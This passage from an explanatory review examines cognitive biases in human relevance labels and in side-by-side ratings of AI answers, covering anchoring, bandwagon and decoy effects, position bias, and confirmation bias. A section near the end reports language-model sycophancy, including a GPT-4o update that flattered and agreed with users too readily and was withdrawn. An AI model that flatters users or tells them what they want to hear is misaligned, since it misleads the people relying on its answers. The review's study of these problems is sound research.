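| Ambiguity | 0.70 | 6 of 9 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Bandwagon | 0.69 | 6 of 9 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Anchoring | 0.63 | 9 of 9 | 0.53 to 0.72 |

Anchoring lowered accuracy the most and was the only manipulation that lowered it significantly in every task. On the medical articles from 2014, anchored workers were 52% accurate, barely better than guessing. The other effects varied widely. Seeing earlier votes lowered accuracy by 22 points on the 1995 news task but only 3 on the 1994 one, where the decoy had no effect.

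The decoy result is the hardest to interpret. Workers in the decoy condition ranked three documents, while workers on the neutral screen judged one, and nobody in this run ranked three documents without a decoy. Some of the drop from 0.79 to 0.71 may come from the switch from judging to ranking.

Eickhoff also pooled the labels from the four biased screens by majority vote. If the errors in these labels had been independent, the pooled labels would have been about 76% accurate, but they reached only 69%, no better than the bandwagon labels alone. Either the biases led to mistakes on the same documents or some documents were hard for everyone. In both cases, collecting more labels of the same kind improves accuracy less than it would if the errors were independent.

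### Effects on search rankings and trained systems

Search researchers use relevance labels much as Arena uses votes. Eickhoff ranked past TREC submissions, between 30 and 178 per task, by their performance under each set of crowd labels. He then compared each ranking with the one produced by the experts' labels, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The lowest correlation, 0.53, came from the anchoring labels for the 2014 medical task, for which neutral labels gave 0.79. He had the submissions for eight of the nine tasks, and in all eight the anchoring labels produced a ranking that correlated less well with the experts' than the neutral labels did.

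Anchoring is a bias in the worker, but here it probably produced mostly noise in the labels. The workers held on to answers that were close to guesses, so their errors were unlikely to favour one search system over another. Such errors make a ranking less precise, but more labels should make it more precise again. If workers had first seen the name of a famous search engine, their errors would have favoured that engine, and more labels would not have helped.

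The labels also affected systems trained on them. Eickhoff trained two ranking programs, LambdaMART (built from decision trees) and DRMM (a neural network), on each set of labels and tested them against the experts' judgments. On news stories, LambdaMART scored 0.38 when trained on expert labels, 0.32 on neutral crowd labels and 0.21 on anchoring labels, on a scale where 1 means the best possible order. The BM25 formula, which needs no training, scored 0.25. LambdaMART did worse than BM25 in all three collections when trained on the anchoring labels.

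### What the experiment can reveal about sources

In Azzopardi's classification, the four biases come from three of the four sources: too much information (anchoring), lack of understanding (bandwagon) and the need to judge quickly (ambiguity and decoy). None comes from the fourth source, memory. Eickhoff deliberately avoided sequence effects by showing one document at a time.

However, he induced the biases without varying their supposed sources. No group had less time than another, so his results can't show that haste caused the ambiguity and decoy effects. Research on other kinds of choice only partly supports haste as a cause. Pettibone (2012), in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, found that decoys generally had less influence when people had less time. In *Fast then Slow*, the decoy effect first grew and then almost disappeared as people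 with a reason to choose well kept thinking. Both results could hold if people need a moment to notice that one option beats the decoy and longer to realise that this is irrelevant. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found that time pressure did not make people more averse to ambiguity.

The anchoring result fits its assigned source poorly, because the harm came from the order of the information rather than the amount. The control group had as much information as the two-step group and still reached 81%, about the same as workers who saw no extra facts.

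The bandwagon results don't clearly track understanding either. Workers generally found medical articles the hardest, but seeing other people's votes lowered their accuracy by only one point in the 2014 and 2016 medical tasks. It lowered accuracy by 19 points in the 2015 task, the easiest of the three. If workers relied more on votes when they understood less, we would expect larger drops in the harder tasks. These results don't support the classification, but they are only weak evidence against it, since workers who start at 68% have less accuracy to lose.

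### Partial replications

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment. *Detecting cognitive bias in a relevance assessment task using an eye tracker* (Harris, 2019) comes closest to repeating the bandwagon part. It also had people judge whether documents were relevant, and it tracked how long they looked at outside information on the screen. According to Azzopardi, Harris's participants also followed earlier votes, and followed them more closely when the figures were true. But true figures made them more accurate, whereas Eickhoff had found the opposite. There is therefore some independent support for the finding that people follow earlier votes, but not for the finding that this harms their accuracy. Following a majority helps much more when its members judged independently than when they copied one another.

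The evidence for the decoy effect is weaker. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for it in three sets of records from people using Chinese search engines in a laboratory. They compared documents that had a decoy, meaning a similar but much less relevant neighbour in the results, with similar documents that had none. The click rates differed significantly in only one dataset (31% against 18%). After adjusting for a document's rank, the task and the user, they found more clicks on documents with decoys in all three. But they did not adjust for relevance. A document could have a decoy only if it was at least two relevance grades above its neighbour, which excluded the least relevant documents from that group but not from the comparison group. People may therefore have clicked more on documents with decoys because those documents were more relevant.

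Consumer researchers have also questioned the attraction effect. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it may occur only in artificial choices where numbers describe the options. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried to produce it 91 times and got 11 reliable effects. Verbal descriptions weakened it, so the jump from 12% to 35% with whole documents is surprising and worth replicating.

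### From search results to model answers

Elangovan and colleagues cite Eickhoff's study to argue that cognitive biases also affect how people evaluate language models. In some evaluations, reviewers see a program's verdict before forming their own, which puts them in a similar position to Eickhoff's two-step workers. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns of anchoring in this situation, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports it among crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions. Researchers also look for these biases in language models that replace human raters. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines the influence of earlier scores, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises tests for the bandwagon effect.

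The lessons are easy to apply. Designers can hide other people's votes until raters have cast their own, and let raters read both answers before asking for any judgment. If the screen shows a detail such as a publication date for only one answer, designers can remove it.

Eickhoff's percentages may not carry over to ratings of AI-generated text. His workers judged each document alone, except in the decoy version, and an expert had already determined the right answer. A rater comparing two decent explanations of a poem may have no such answer to match. The ambiguity effect would also work differently in a side-by-side comparison. A worker who becomes stricter can reject every document with missing values, but a rater who has to pick a winner can't reject both answers, so missing information should matter mainly when only one answer lacks it.

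Eickhoff also designed his screens to induce the biases. The 16 points lost to anchoring show how much harm a bad design can do, but few designers would ask for a vote before showing the text. The bandwagon screen is more realistic, since a website might well display true vote counts.

Low pay may have made the effects larger. At 3 cents a label, a worker who spends a minute on each document earns $1.80 an hour, so keeping a first vote or copying the majority is a sensible way to save time. Azzopardi suspects that people with nothing at stake in the answer may show stronger biases, and Eickhoff recommended repeating the work in a laboratory. Better incentives may not be enough, though. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well annotators corrected an AI system's suggestions. Visitors to Arena are unpaid, but they have usually asked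 their own question, so they have more reason than Eickhoff's workers to read the answers carefully. Unlike those workers, they don't have to meet an accuracy threshold.

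## Position bias and anchoring

When the left answer in a side-by-side comparison wins more often than it should, three biases could be contributing. Position bias, in the strict sense, is an advantage from the answer's place on the screen alone. Primacy is an advantage from being read first, as the left answer is by raters who read from left to right. Anchoring occurs when part of the answer's content, such as a price or a level of detail, becomes the reference point and influences how raters judge the other answer.

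Unlike the other two, anchoring can help or hurt the second answer, depending on what the first one contains. In the earlier repair example, $900 on the left makes $300 on the right look too low, but it would make $850 look reasonable. Position bias would favour the left answer in both cases.

The swap test can't separate the three, because exchanging the two answers changes everything at once. Two other experiments come closer.

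| What the experimenter does | Place on the screen | Reading order | Content read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps left and right | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Keeps the sides but reveals the right answer first | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Keeps the sides and the order but edits a figure in the first answer | Same | Same | Changes |

### Why people click the top search result

Clicks fall steeply from the top of a page of search results, but a good search engine also puts the best results there, so click counts alone can't separate the effect of position from that of quality. To separate the two, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they searched with Google. Some students saw Google's own order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole list reversed. The students looked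 at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first much more often, and the first position kept an advantage even when the two were swapped.

An overlapping team, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, reported in *In Google We Trust* (2007) that students favoured higher links even when their descriptions were less relevant. Students who were given worse rankings examined the results more closely but succeeded less often. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth also reversed the lists in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (2008). Their participants sometimes sought out the best results at the bottom, but generally favoured the top.

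So place matters apart from quality. To compare the rival explanations (saved effort, trust in the ranking and primacy), it helps to split a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(look at the link) × P(click, having looked)

Saving effort should mainly lower the first term for links far down the list, because a searcher who takes the first acceptable result never reaches the eighth. It explains the gap between the top two less well, since the students looked at both, but it could still contribute if they read the first description carefully and only glanced at the second.

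Trust affects the second term. If trust explains the clicks, the students followed a sensible rule that the experimenters made unreliable. Primacy also affects the second term, but through reading order, because the first description creates an impression that the next one must be strong enough to change.

One could test these explanations by telling people that the order is random. An advantage based on trust should then disappear, while one based on effort or primacy should remain. Trust should also change with the search engine's reputation. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated Pan's experiment about a decade later and reported the result in the title of their 2018 paper, *We Still Trust in Google, but Less than 10 Years Ago*.

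On a site that shuffles the answers, trust in their order doesn't explain a preference for the left side. Such a preference, like the one Arena now corrects for, is more likely to come from effort, primacy or a habit carried over from search pages.

Position bias can also favour later items. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that the shoppers habitually looked at everything before choosing, which favoured the pairs they saw last. Almost all the shoppers denied that position could have affected them, which counts against the reflection test.

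Searchers and shoppers may differ in when they stop looking. People who take the first acceptable option favour options listed early, while people who inspect every option may favour those listed late.

### Two code completions, one above the other

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that showed programmers two completions of their code, one above the other, each from a different model. Users accepted the top one with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab, and each acceptance counted as a vote. They could also ignore both and keep typing. The extension put the models in random order and waited until both completions were ready, so neither appeared earlier.

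In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, 86% of them for the top completion. Quality can't explain this, because each model was as likely to be on top as at the bottom. If some votes went to the top automatically and the rest split evenly, then 72% were automatic, since 72 plus half of the remaining 28 is 86.

The top completion had advantages besides its position. Users probably read it first, and they could accept it with a single key, Tab. Many were already in the habit of pressing Tab, because ordinary coding assistants show one suggestion and programmers accept it with that key. Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing Tab by instinct. The median user took 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, or 7 seconds overall. The researchers concluded that users had considered both completions rather than choosing the top one automatically.

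But 6 seconds is also long enough to read one short completion and accept it, and a further analysis by the same team supports this explanation. When users chose the bottom completion, they took longer if the two were very similar, as expected if they were comparing them. When users chose the top one, similarity made no such difference.

Many users may have accepted the top completion if it was good enough and read the bottom one only if it wasn't. This is satisficing, and it makes sense for a programmer who is midway through a function and wants working code, not a ranking of models. A vote for the top completion would then show that it was acceptable, not that it was better than the other. Chi and colleagues could test the effect of the keystroke by assigning Tab to the bottom completion for half of the users. If users favored whichever completion Tab accepted, position and reading order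 would explain little of the preference.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, studied how well language models predict programmers' choices. To address position bias, they kept only votes for the second completion, since users might have accepted the first without really comparing the two. This filter is reasonable because someone who passes over the top completion and presses the harder key has probably read both. On 30 of the examples, the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original user 83% of the time, compared with 70% for chat answers and 67% for edits to existing code, which came from other datasets. With 30 examples each, the gap between completions and chat is only four examples, so it is only weak evidence that the filtered votes were more careful.

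If the filter removes votes in proportion, it discards six out of every seven. The remaining votes aren't a representative sample, because they come from pairs in which the top completion was poor or the bottom one was clearly better. The filter also makes the second completion the "correct" choice in every example. A model judge that always picked the second would get a perfect score, so Mittal and colleagues had to show the model judges each pair in both orders.

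### When option 1 is always right

The same confusion of position and correctness can make a bias appear where there may be none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave paid participants questions from several tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions. Participants chose option 1 in 38.2% of 513 GPQA responses, but in only 20.9% of 1,618 responses to the other multiple-choice questions. The difference is far too large to be chance, and Xu and colleagues discuss it as a positional bias.

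However, the GPQA file stores the correct answer first, and the study displayed the options in that order. Option 1 was always correct, so the share of people who chose it is the share who answered correctly. In a separate table for the questions used in the final test, individual accuracy on GPQA is 38.3%.

A little algebra shows how little the figure reveals. Suppose that a share k of participants know the answer, and that the others guess, choosing option 1 with probability g. Then

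P(option 1) = k + (1 − k) × g

If the guessers favour no option, g is 0.25, and k must be about 0.18 to produce 38.2%. If nobody knows the answer, k is 0, and the guessers must choose option 1 in 38.2% of cases. Each value of g between these two has a matching k that fits equally well. Some participants probably knew the answer or found it, because the rules allowed them to search the web and consult AI tools.

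Shuffling the options would have distinguished knowledge from position bias. Without a bias, people would still be right about 38% of the time but would choose option 1 only a quarter of the time. With no knowledge and a strong bias, they would be right a quarter of the time and choose option 1 about 38% of the time.

The comparison with the other questions doesn't help, because we can't tell whether 20.9% is high or low without knowing how many options each question had. Xu and colleagues measure the 20.9% against a chance rate of 25%, which is correct for four options, but their rules admitted questions with 2 to 11 options. On a question with ten options, random guessing would pick option 1 only 10% of the time.

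They point out, fairly, that GPQA supplied only 88 of the 952 questions in their final test, so the fixed order could hardly have changed their main conclusions. But if the bias was real, it made the participants look better at hard science than they were. Similarly, if a researcher always puts her new model on the left in a side-by-side comparison, a preference for the left looks like a preference for the new model.

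### A reference reply worth 100 points

Eickhoff's workers anchored on their own early votes, but people rating chatbots can also anchor on an example that the designer supplies to help them. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 crowdworkers to rate replies that three chatbots had written to conversations from Reddit. The workers scored 50 sets of replies for readability and for coherence (how well a reply suited the conversation). They used magnitude estimation, in which raters can enter any number and should give twice the score to a reply that seems twice as good.

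For 41 of the workers, the screen also showed the reply from the original Reddit conversation, labelled with a score of 100 on both qualities. Some workers answered both questions on one screen, and others answered one question at a time. In the table, agreement is an intraclass correlation, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none.

| Questions per screen | Reference reply | Mean rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
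|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Two | Yes | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One | No | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One | Yes | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference reply moved the ratings towards 100, and agreement rose in three cases out of four. Earlier researchers had recommended reference replies because they made ratings more consistent, but Santhanam and colleagues suspect that anchoring may cause this consistency. If all the workers start from 100 and adjust too little, they will agree more without being more accurate. This is a serious worry because researchers often treat high agreement as a sign of good data, and this study had no gold label to check the ratings against.

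The experiment doesn't prove that anchoring occurred, though. When workers can enter any number, one worker's 60 may mean the same as another's 75. A reference reply gives them a common scale, which is a legitimate reason for them to agree more. The higher average isn't necessarily a mistake either, since nobody knows what the correct average was.

Santhanam and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the number or the text of the reference caused the change. A better test would label the reference "100" for everybody but show some workers a good reply and others a bad one. The group shown the bad reference would score the same chatbot much higher if workers were comparing it with the reference text, but about the same as the other group if they were anchored on the number.

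The reference raised the average by 14 points when both questions shared a screen and by 8 when they didn't. Santhanam and colleagues plan to study whether separate screens weaken anchoring. They may, but each group had only about 20 workers, and the worst result in the table, an agreement of 0.15 on coherence, came from the group with separate screens and no reference.

### Anchors that people bring with them

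Lau and Coiera (2007), in *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?*, use "anchoring" to mean the influence of a person's earlier belief. They asked students health questions, such as whether vitamin C prevents colds, let them search for evidence, and asked again. After searching, 94.3% of the students who had first answered correctly were right, compared with 62.2% of those who had first answered incorrectly. A reanalysis of older data from 75 doctors and nurses showed a similar gap, 77.6% against 54.9%.

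Lau and Coiera reasoned that without anchoring, both groups should end up right equally often if they read equally good evidence. This standard is very strict. The first answers were not randomly assigned, and students who started out right may have known more about health or been better at reading the evidence. It is also sensible to give some weight to what one already knows. And students corrected 69 of the 111 wrong first answers, so any anchoring was far from complete.

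If students' beliefs made them reluctant to change their answers, the most confident students should have changed theirs least. After searching, students kept 79% of their "very confident" answers and 67% of their "not confident" ones. This difference is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. For the clinicians, the link between confidence and keeping an answer was borderline.

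Lau and Coiera also looked at reading order. They counted a document as supporting the right answer if people who finished with the right answer had opened it more often than people who finished with a wrong one. Then they checked how often a person's final answer matched the answer supported by each document they had opened. For students, it matched 92.4% of the time for the first document, 89.5% for those in the middle and 83.8% for the last, which looks like a primacy effect. Clinicians showed no clear pattern, with 75.3% for the first document, 72.8% for the middle ones and 73.5% for the last.

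The students chose which pages to open and when to stop, so there is another possible explanation. A student who found a convincing page first may have opened the others only to check it. Her answer would then match the first page most closely because it was convincing, not because it came first.

The same students then answered more questions using modified versions of the search screen. The redesign reduced order effects but not anchoring. That failure is less surprising if the "anchor" was a belief the students held before searching, which rearranging documents can't change. A designer should therefore first ask whether the anchor is on the screen.

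### AI summaries and suggestions that come first

Designers can control whether people see a machine's opinion before or after the material it describes. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of this order with 278 participants who judged four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. After reading the seller's description, half the participants saw an AI-generated summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step, including the description. The summaries and reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes disagreed. To keep the summaries comparable, the researchers took Amazon's own text and reversed its judgments, for example by changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use".

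The study's statistical model estimates that a summary moved people's attitude about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came first and about 0.4 points when it came second, while reviews had roughly the same influence in either position. When the two sources conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchored judgment, and that only reviews could dislodge an existing anchor.

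Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Lau and Coiera's, but anchoring isn't the only explanation. Someone who has just read the reviews learns little from a summary of reviews and can reasonably ignore it, but someone who has read only the summary can still learn a lot from the reviews, including whether the complaints are serious. That would produce the same lopsided pattern without any failure to adjust. The five-point scale also limits how far ratings can move, because a participant who has already given the top rating can't raise it when the second source agrees with the first.

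Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. In the model, a negative summary shown first lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only about 0.3. Part of the gap may arise because a seller's description is unlikely to leave people with a low opinion of a product, so a positive summary has less room to raise it.

Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Like the shoppers with the stockings, they could not reliably report what had influenced them. A rater who sees an AI-written critique above the answers she is judging may also misjudge its influence on her, though she is grading text rather than deciding whether to buy a product.

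On 122 test questions where their model, GPT-5-mini, was unsure, Xu and colleagues compared people working alone with people who saw the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. The suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on the questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it had got wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time.

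That figure, which Xu and colleagues describe as overreliance, is weaker evidence of anchoring than it seems, because people working alone were right on only 19.3% of those questions and most would have answered wrongly anyway. With the suggestions, accuracy was 24.6%, a difference that could be chance. If wrong suggestions had been leading people away from correct answers, accuracy should have fallen. The average may hide some harm, because the model's second suggestion was sometimes right even when its main answer was wrong. On 15 questions where both suggestions were wrong, most people working alone were right and most people with suggestions were wrong. Most of these majorities came from about three people each, so a few would have flipped by chance.

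Xu and colleagues also suggest that participants anchored on the first of the two suggestions and discounted the second. When people missed an available correct answer on GPQA and one other test, it was often the second suggestion, but only seven questions fit that description. The model presumably listed its best guess first. If so, preferring the first suggestion is usually wise, and people who do so will miss correct answers listed second even without anchoring. Showing the two suggestions in random order, without saying which one the model preferred, would separate anchoring from sensible trust in the model's ranking.

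The obvious precaution is to ask raters for their own judgment before showing them the machine's assessment, although, like Eickhoff's workers, they may then be slow to change their answers. This hardly matters when the researcher wants independent human judgment, because the first answer provides it. It matters more when the machine's assessment is meant to help raters catch errors, since they may keep a mistake that it correctly flagged.

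## Confirmation bias and framing

Lau and Coiera called a student's earlier belief an anchor, but most psychologists would describe its influence as confirmation bias. A belief can influence what the rater looks for, how she weighs what she finds, and which answer she chooses.

Suppose a rater believes that soap ruins cast-iron pans. She may ask a leading question, such as "Why does soap ruin cast iron?", or finish reading only the answer that agrees with her. She may read both answers carefully but demand stronger evidence from the one that disagrees. Or she may see that the disagreeing answer is better supported and still vote for the other because she enjoys being told she is right. Her vote is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Making her read both answers would help in the first case but not in the last.

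### What people look for

White's *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013) is the study researchers cite most often on beliefs and web search. White combined a survey about people's past searches, human labels of search results, and search engine logs. He focused on yes-or-no health questions and treated physicians' answers as correct. Searchers favoured "yes" more than the physicians' answers justified, and so did the search engine's results.

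Elangovan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that confirmation bias affects evaluation. But the logs record clicks rather than beliefs, so searchers who preferred "yes" did not necessarily believe it already. Azzopardi points out that people may phrase queries positively because they have learned that search engines handle "not" badly.

White and Horvitz later addressed part of this problem in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*. They asked participants before, during and after a search what they believed about medical treatments and how confident they were. They still found confirmation bias after correcting for the slant of the search results. In *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, White also reported that searching changed people's earlier beliefs only slightly. That alone doesn't show a bias, since people who start out well informed should not change their minds much.

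Knobloch-Westerwick, Johnson and Westerwick (2015), in *Confirmation Bias in Online Searches*, recorded the attitudes of people living in the United States and later timed their reading as they browsed search results on four political topics. Participants preferred articles that agreed with them. Knobloch-Westerwick, Mothes and colleagues (2015), in *Political Online Information Searching in Germany and the United States*, repeated the experiment with 121 people before the 2013 German election. For each topic, participants had two minutes to browse four articles, two that agreed with them and two that disagreed. Each pair had one source of high credibility and one of low credibility. The Germans also spent longer on agreeing articles, though the preference was weaker than in the American study. The studies differed in more than nationality, since the German sample included many students and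 two of the four topics were different.

Reading time is an ambiguous measure, because some psychologists predict that people will spend longer on opposing arguments in order to refute them. In these studies, however, people who spent longer on opposing articles held weaker attitudes afterward, which suggests that they were not just looking for flaws. The bias seems to have mainly affected what people chose to read, and less how they weighed it. This is uncertain because participants chose how long to read, and those who spent longer on opposing articles may have been less committed from the start.

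A rater comparing two answers side by side can favor the one she agrees with by checking only the other for errors. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of containing an error that a quick check would reveal. The rater rejects the answer she checked if she finds an error and otherwise chooses at random. She therefore picks the answer she agrees with 65% of the time (30% plus half of the remaining 70%), even though she weighs everything she finds fairly. Instructing raters to check the same number of claims in each answer would remove this advantage.

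On a site like Arena, the rater also writes the prompt. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied searches on health, finance and politics using Google, ChatGPT and an AI-powered version of Bing. They found that people's beliefs lead them to write narrow queries, and that tools designed to return the most relevant results then reinforce those beliefs. Changing the algorithm to give broader results worked better than trying to change the users.

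In a comparison, both models receive the same slanted prompt, so the slant doesn't automatically favor either one. If both accept a false premise and explain why soap ruins cast iron, the rater can't penalize that error by choosing one over the other. The slant matters when one model accepts the premise and the other corrects it, because the rater's belief in the premise then counts against the model that corrected it.

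### Suggested questions that reduced searching

An obvious remedy for people's tendency to look for agreement is to show them opposing information. Pothirattanachaikul, in *A Study on Understanding and Encouraging Alternative Information Search*, tried this with the "People also ask" box used by search engines. Participants first said whether they thought a treatment, such as acupuncture for back pain, worked, then searched for the answer on a customised search engine. In some conditions, a box of related questions appeared above fifty ordinary results, and clicking a question revealed an answer. The experimenter varied whether the first answer agreed with the participant's belief.

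Participants who saw the box made fewer queries and spent less time on the results page. Those who first saw an answer that contradicted their belief were also less likely to interact with the page. Azzopardi interprets this as people avoiding unwelcome facts (information avoidance).

That is a possible explanation, but the box reduced searching in general, so it may have just answered the question. Someone who stops after reading a clear medical answer may have accepted it. A change of mind would show in the person's final belief, but the experiment could not confirm any effect on beliefs because too few participants had opened a contradicting answer first, and those who did had chosen to click on the question.

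An earlier experiment in the same thesis had found nearly the opposite. Pothirattanachaikul inserted a prepared document in second place among the search results. Participants whose beliefs it contradicted made more queries and were more likely to change their minds. People may therefore search further when they meet an opposing view in one document among others, but stop when they meet it in a short answer at the top of the page.

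The inserted documents came in two designs with identical text, one credible-looking and one not. People who already agreed with the document were likely to keep their belief when it looked credible. This combined effect of appearance and prior belief would be hard to detect in a vote between two chatbots.

Both experiments measured beliefs about topics that most people may never have considered. In the document experiment, participants reported knowing nothing at all about the topic in 690 of 809 cases but still had to lean towards yes or no, so many of these "beliefs" were probably guesses. Someone whose family has relied on acupuncture for years might react quite differently to an answer that says it doesn't work.

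Encouraging people to think harder has had mixed results too. Azzopardi describes a study in which the search box suggested queries meant to promote critical thinking. Participants did not spend longer on the task overall, but the more educated ones made more queries and checked their sources more carefully. Reminding raters to "keep an open mind" may likewise mostly help the more educated ones, who probably need the reminder least.

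### How people weigh evidence they dislike

The evidence is weaker for the second step. Azzopardi reports one study in which people's prior beliefs had little influence on how credible they rated search results, although the researchers had expected lower ratings for results that contradicted those beliefs. People can avoid an article and still acknowledge that its source is respectable.

Fact-checking is a harder test, because workers must judge whether a claim is true and experts have already supplied an answer. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), Draws, La Barbera and colleagues began with existing labels from 200 American workers for 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Workers, especially Republicans, seemed to rate statements from their own side slightly too generously. The researchers then wrote down their hypotheses and collected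 new data to test them.

| Hypothesis | Result in the new data |
|---|---|
| Workers overestimate how true statements are | Supported: 0.33 too high on average, on a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true) |
| Workers are more generous to speakers they like | Supported: a correlation of 0.25 between liking and overestimation |
| Workers are more generous to statements that match their party | No evidence |
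| More confident workers make larger errors | Supported |

The test of confirmation bias, in the third row, found no evidence of it, but that result is largely inconclusive. The researchers used a worker's party as a stand-in for her opinion, but a Democrat may disagree with many things Democratic politicians say. A third of the statements came from Australian politicians, whose parties don't correspond exactly to those of the American workers. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that workers' political background did affect their judgments.

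The correlation with liking is clearer but modest. At 0.25, it means that liking accounts for about 6% of the variation in the errors. The researchers did not control which speakers workers liked, so workers could also have liked a speaker more because the statement seemed true. The sample was also unusual because only about 300 of the 2,742 workers who started the study finished it.

In the first set of data, party loyalty sometimes made workers more accurate. Because they generally believed too much, their extra suspicion of the other party brought their ratings closer to the experts'. Removing a bias may therefore lower accuracy if an opposite bias remains.

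Some designers give more weight to raters who say they are confident. In this task, that would have favoured the less accurate workers. Draws and colleagues also recommend hiding who made a statement when the worker doesn't need to know.

*Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) later listed 221 biases, identified 39 that might affect fact-checking, and proposed 11 countermeasures. Like the earlier checklist for crowdsourcing, the list covers possible biases, not measured ones.

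### Votes for answers that agree

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) is the best-known test of the third step, choosing. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The paper used about 15,000 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A language model labelled the answers for features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's views, and a regression estimated how well each feature predicted the choice. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors.

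The study doesn't establish that agreement caused the votes, because users are often right and a good answer then agrees with them. The regression controlled for truthfulness, but only as judged by a labelling model that could make mistakes. In a separate test with common misconceptions, people usually preferred a true answer to a well-written one that endorsed the misconception. They sometimes preferred the false answer, though, and users being right can't explain those choices.

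The same problem has appeared in much newer models than those in that study. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it, because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which can favour agreeable answers. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, while some expert testers had felt that something was off. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, because OpenAI had made several changes at once, but the episode shows that people can like individual answers from a model whose general behaviour they would object to.

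Cheng and colleagues provided experimental evidence later that year in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Across two experiments, about 1,600 people read or received advice about conflicts with other people. Those given advice that took the user's side rated it higher in quality and trusted the model more, but became less willing to repair the conflict. Because the researchers controlled the advice, this is stronger evidence of cause than Sharma's regression. But these participants had no other answer to compare the advice with. In a side-by-side comparison, a more candid answer might make the flattery obvious.

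Studies also need to measure agreement and flattery separately, because an answer can praise a question and then reject its premise, or endorse the premise without praise. A 2026 regression on Arena votes found no effect of flattery, but that doesn't rule out an advantage for answers that agree with the user.

### When doubt is reasonable

A defender of the raters could object that people should doubt claims that contradict what they have good reason to believe. A chemist who reads that water boils at 90 °C at sea level is right to suspect the text and not her education. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, supports this:

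odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a father asks two chatbots whether antibiotics will help his daughter get over a cold. Answer A is that they won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. This is true, but he was hoping for a quick cure. Answer B is that they will shorten the illness, which is false but welcome.

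He is 80% sure that antibiotics help. If he considers the chatbots equally reliable, their contradictory claims cancel out and he stays 80% sure, so he votes for B. His vote would be wrong according to an answer key, but it is a sensible conclusion from what he believed.

The weak point is the 80%. If it rests on his own cold clearing up after he took antibiotics, it isn't well founded, since colds clear up anyway. The objection is a much better defense for the chemist than for the father, though both may feel equally certain.

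Now suppose the father reads a review of medical trials that A links to. If results like these are twenty times as likely when antibiotics don't help as when they do, his odds fall from four to one in favour to five to one against, or about a 17% probability that antibiotics help. If he still rates B as more accurate, his earlier belief no longer justifies that rating. He may have reasons to distrust the review, but then he should also distrust an equally good review that supports B.

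The objection also justifies only beliefs, and B appeals to the father partly because he wants it to be true. To separate beliefs from hopes, a researcher could find parents of sick children and people without children who are all exactly 50% sure, so that belief gives neither group a reason to prefer A or B. If the parents choose B more often, their hopes are a likely explanation. The party labels in the fact-checking study don't separate beliefs from hopes, and neither does a regression that treats agreement with a user's beliefs and preferences as one feature.

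A habit that is reasonable for each person can still distort a leaderboard, as with the raters who always pick the longer text. The father's first vote mostly reflects what he thought before he read anything. If many fathers shared his belief, their votes would raise the ranking of the model that gave the false answer.

### Beliefs about the author

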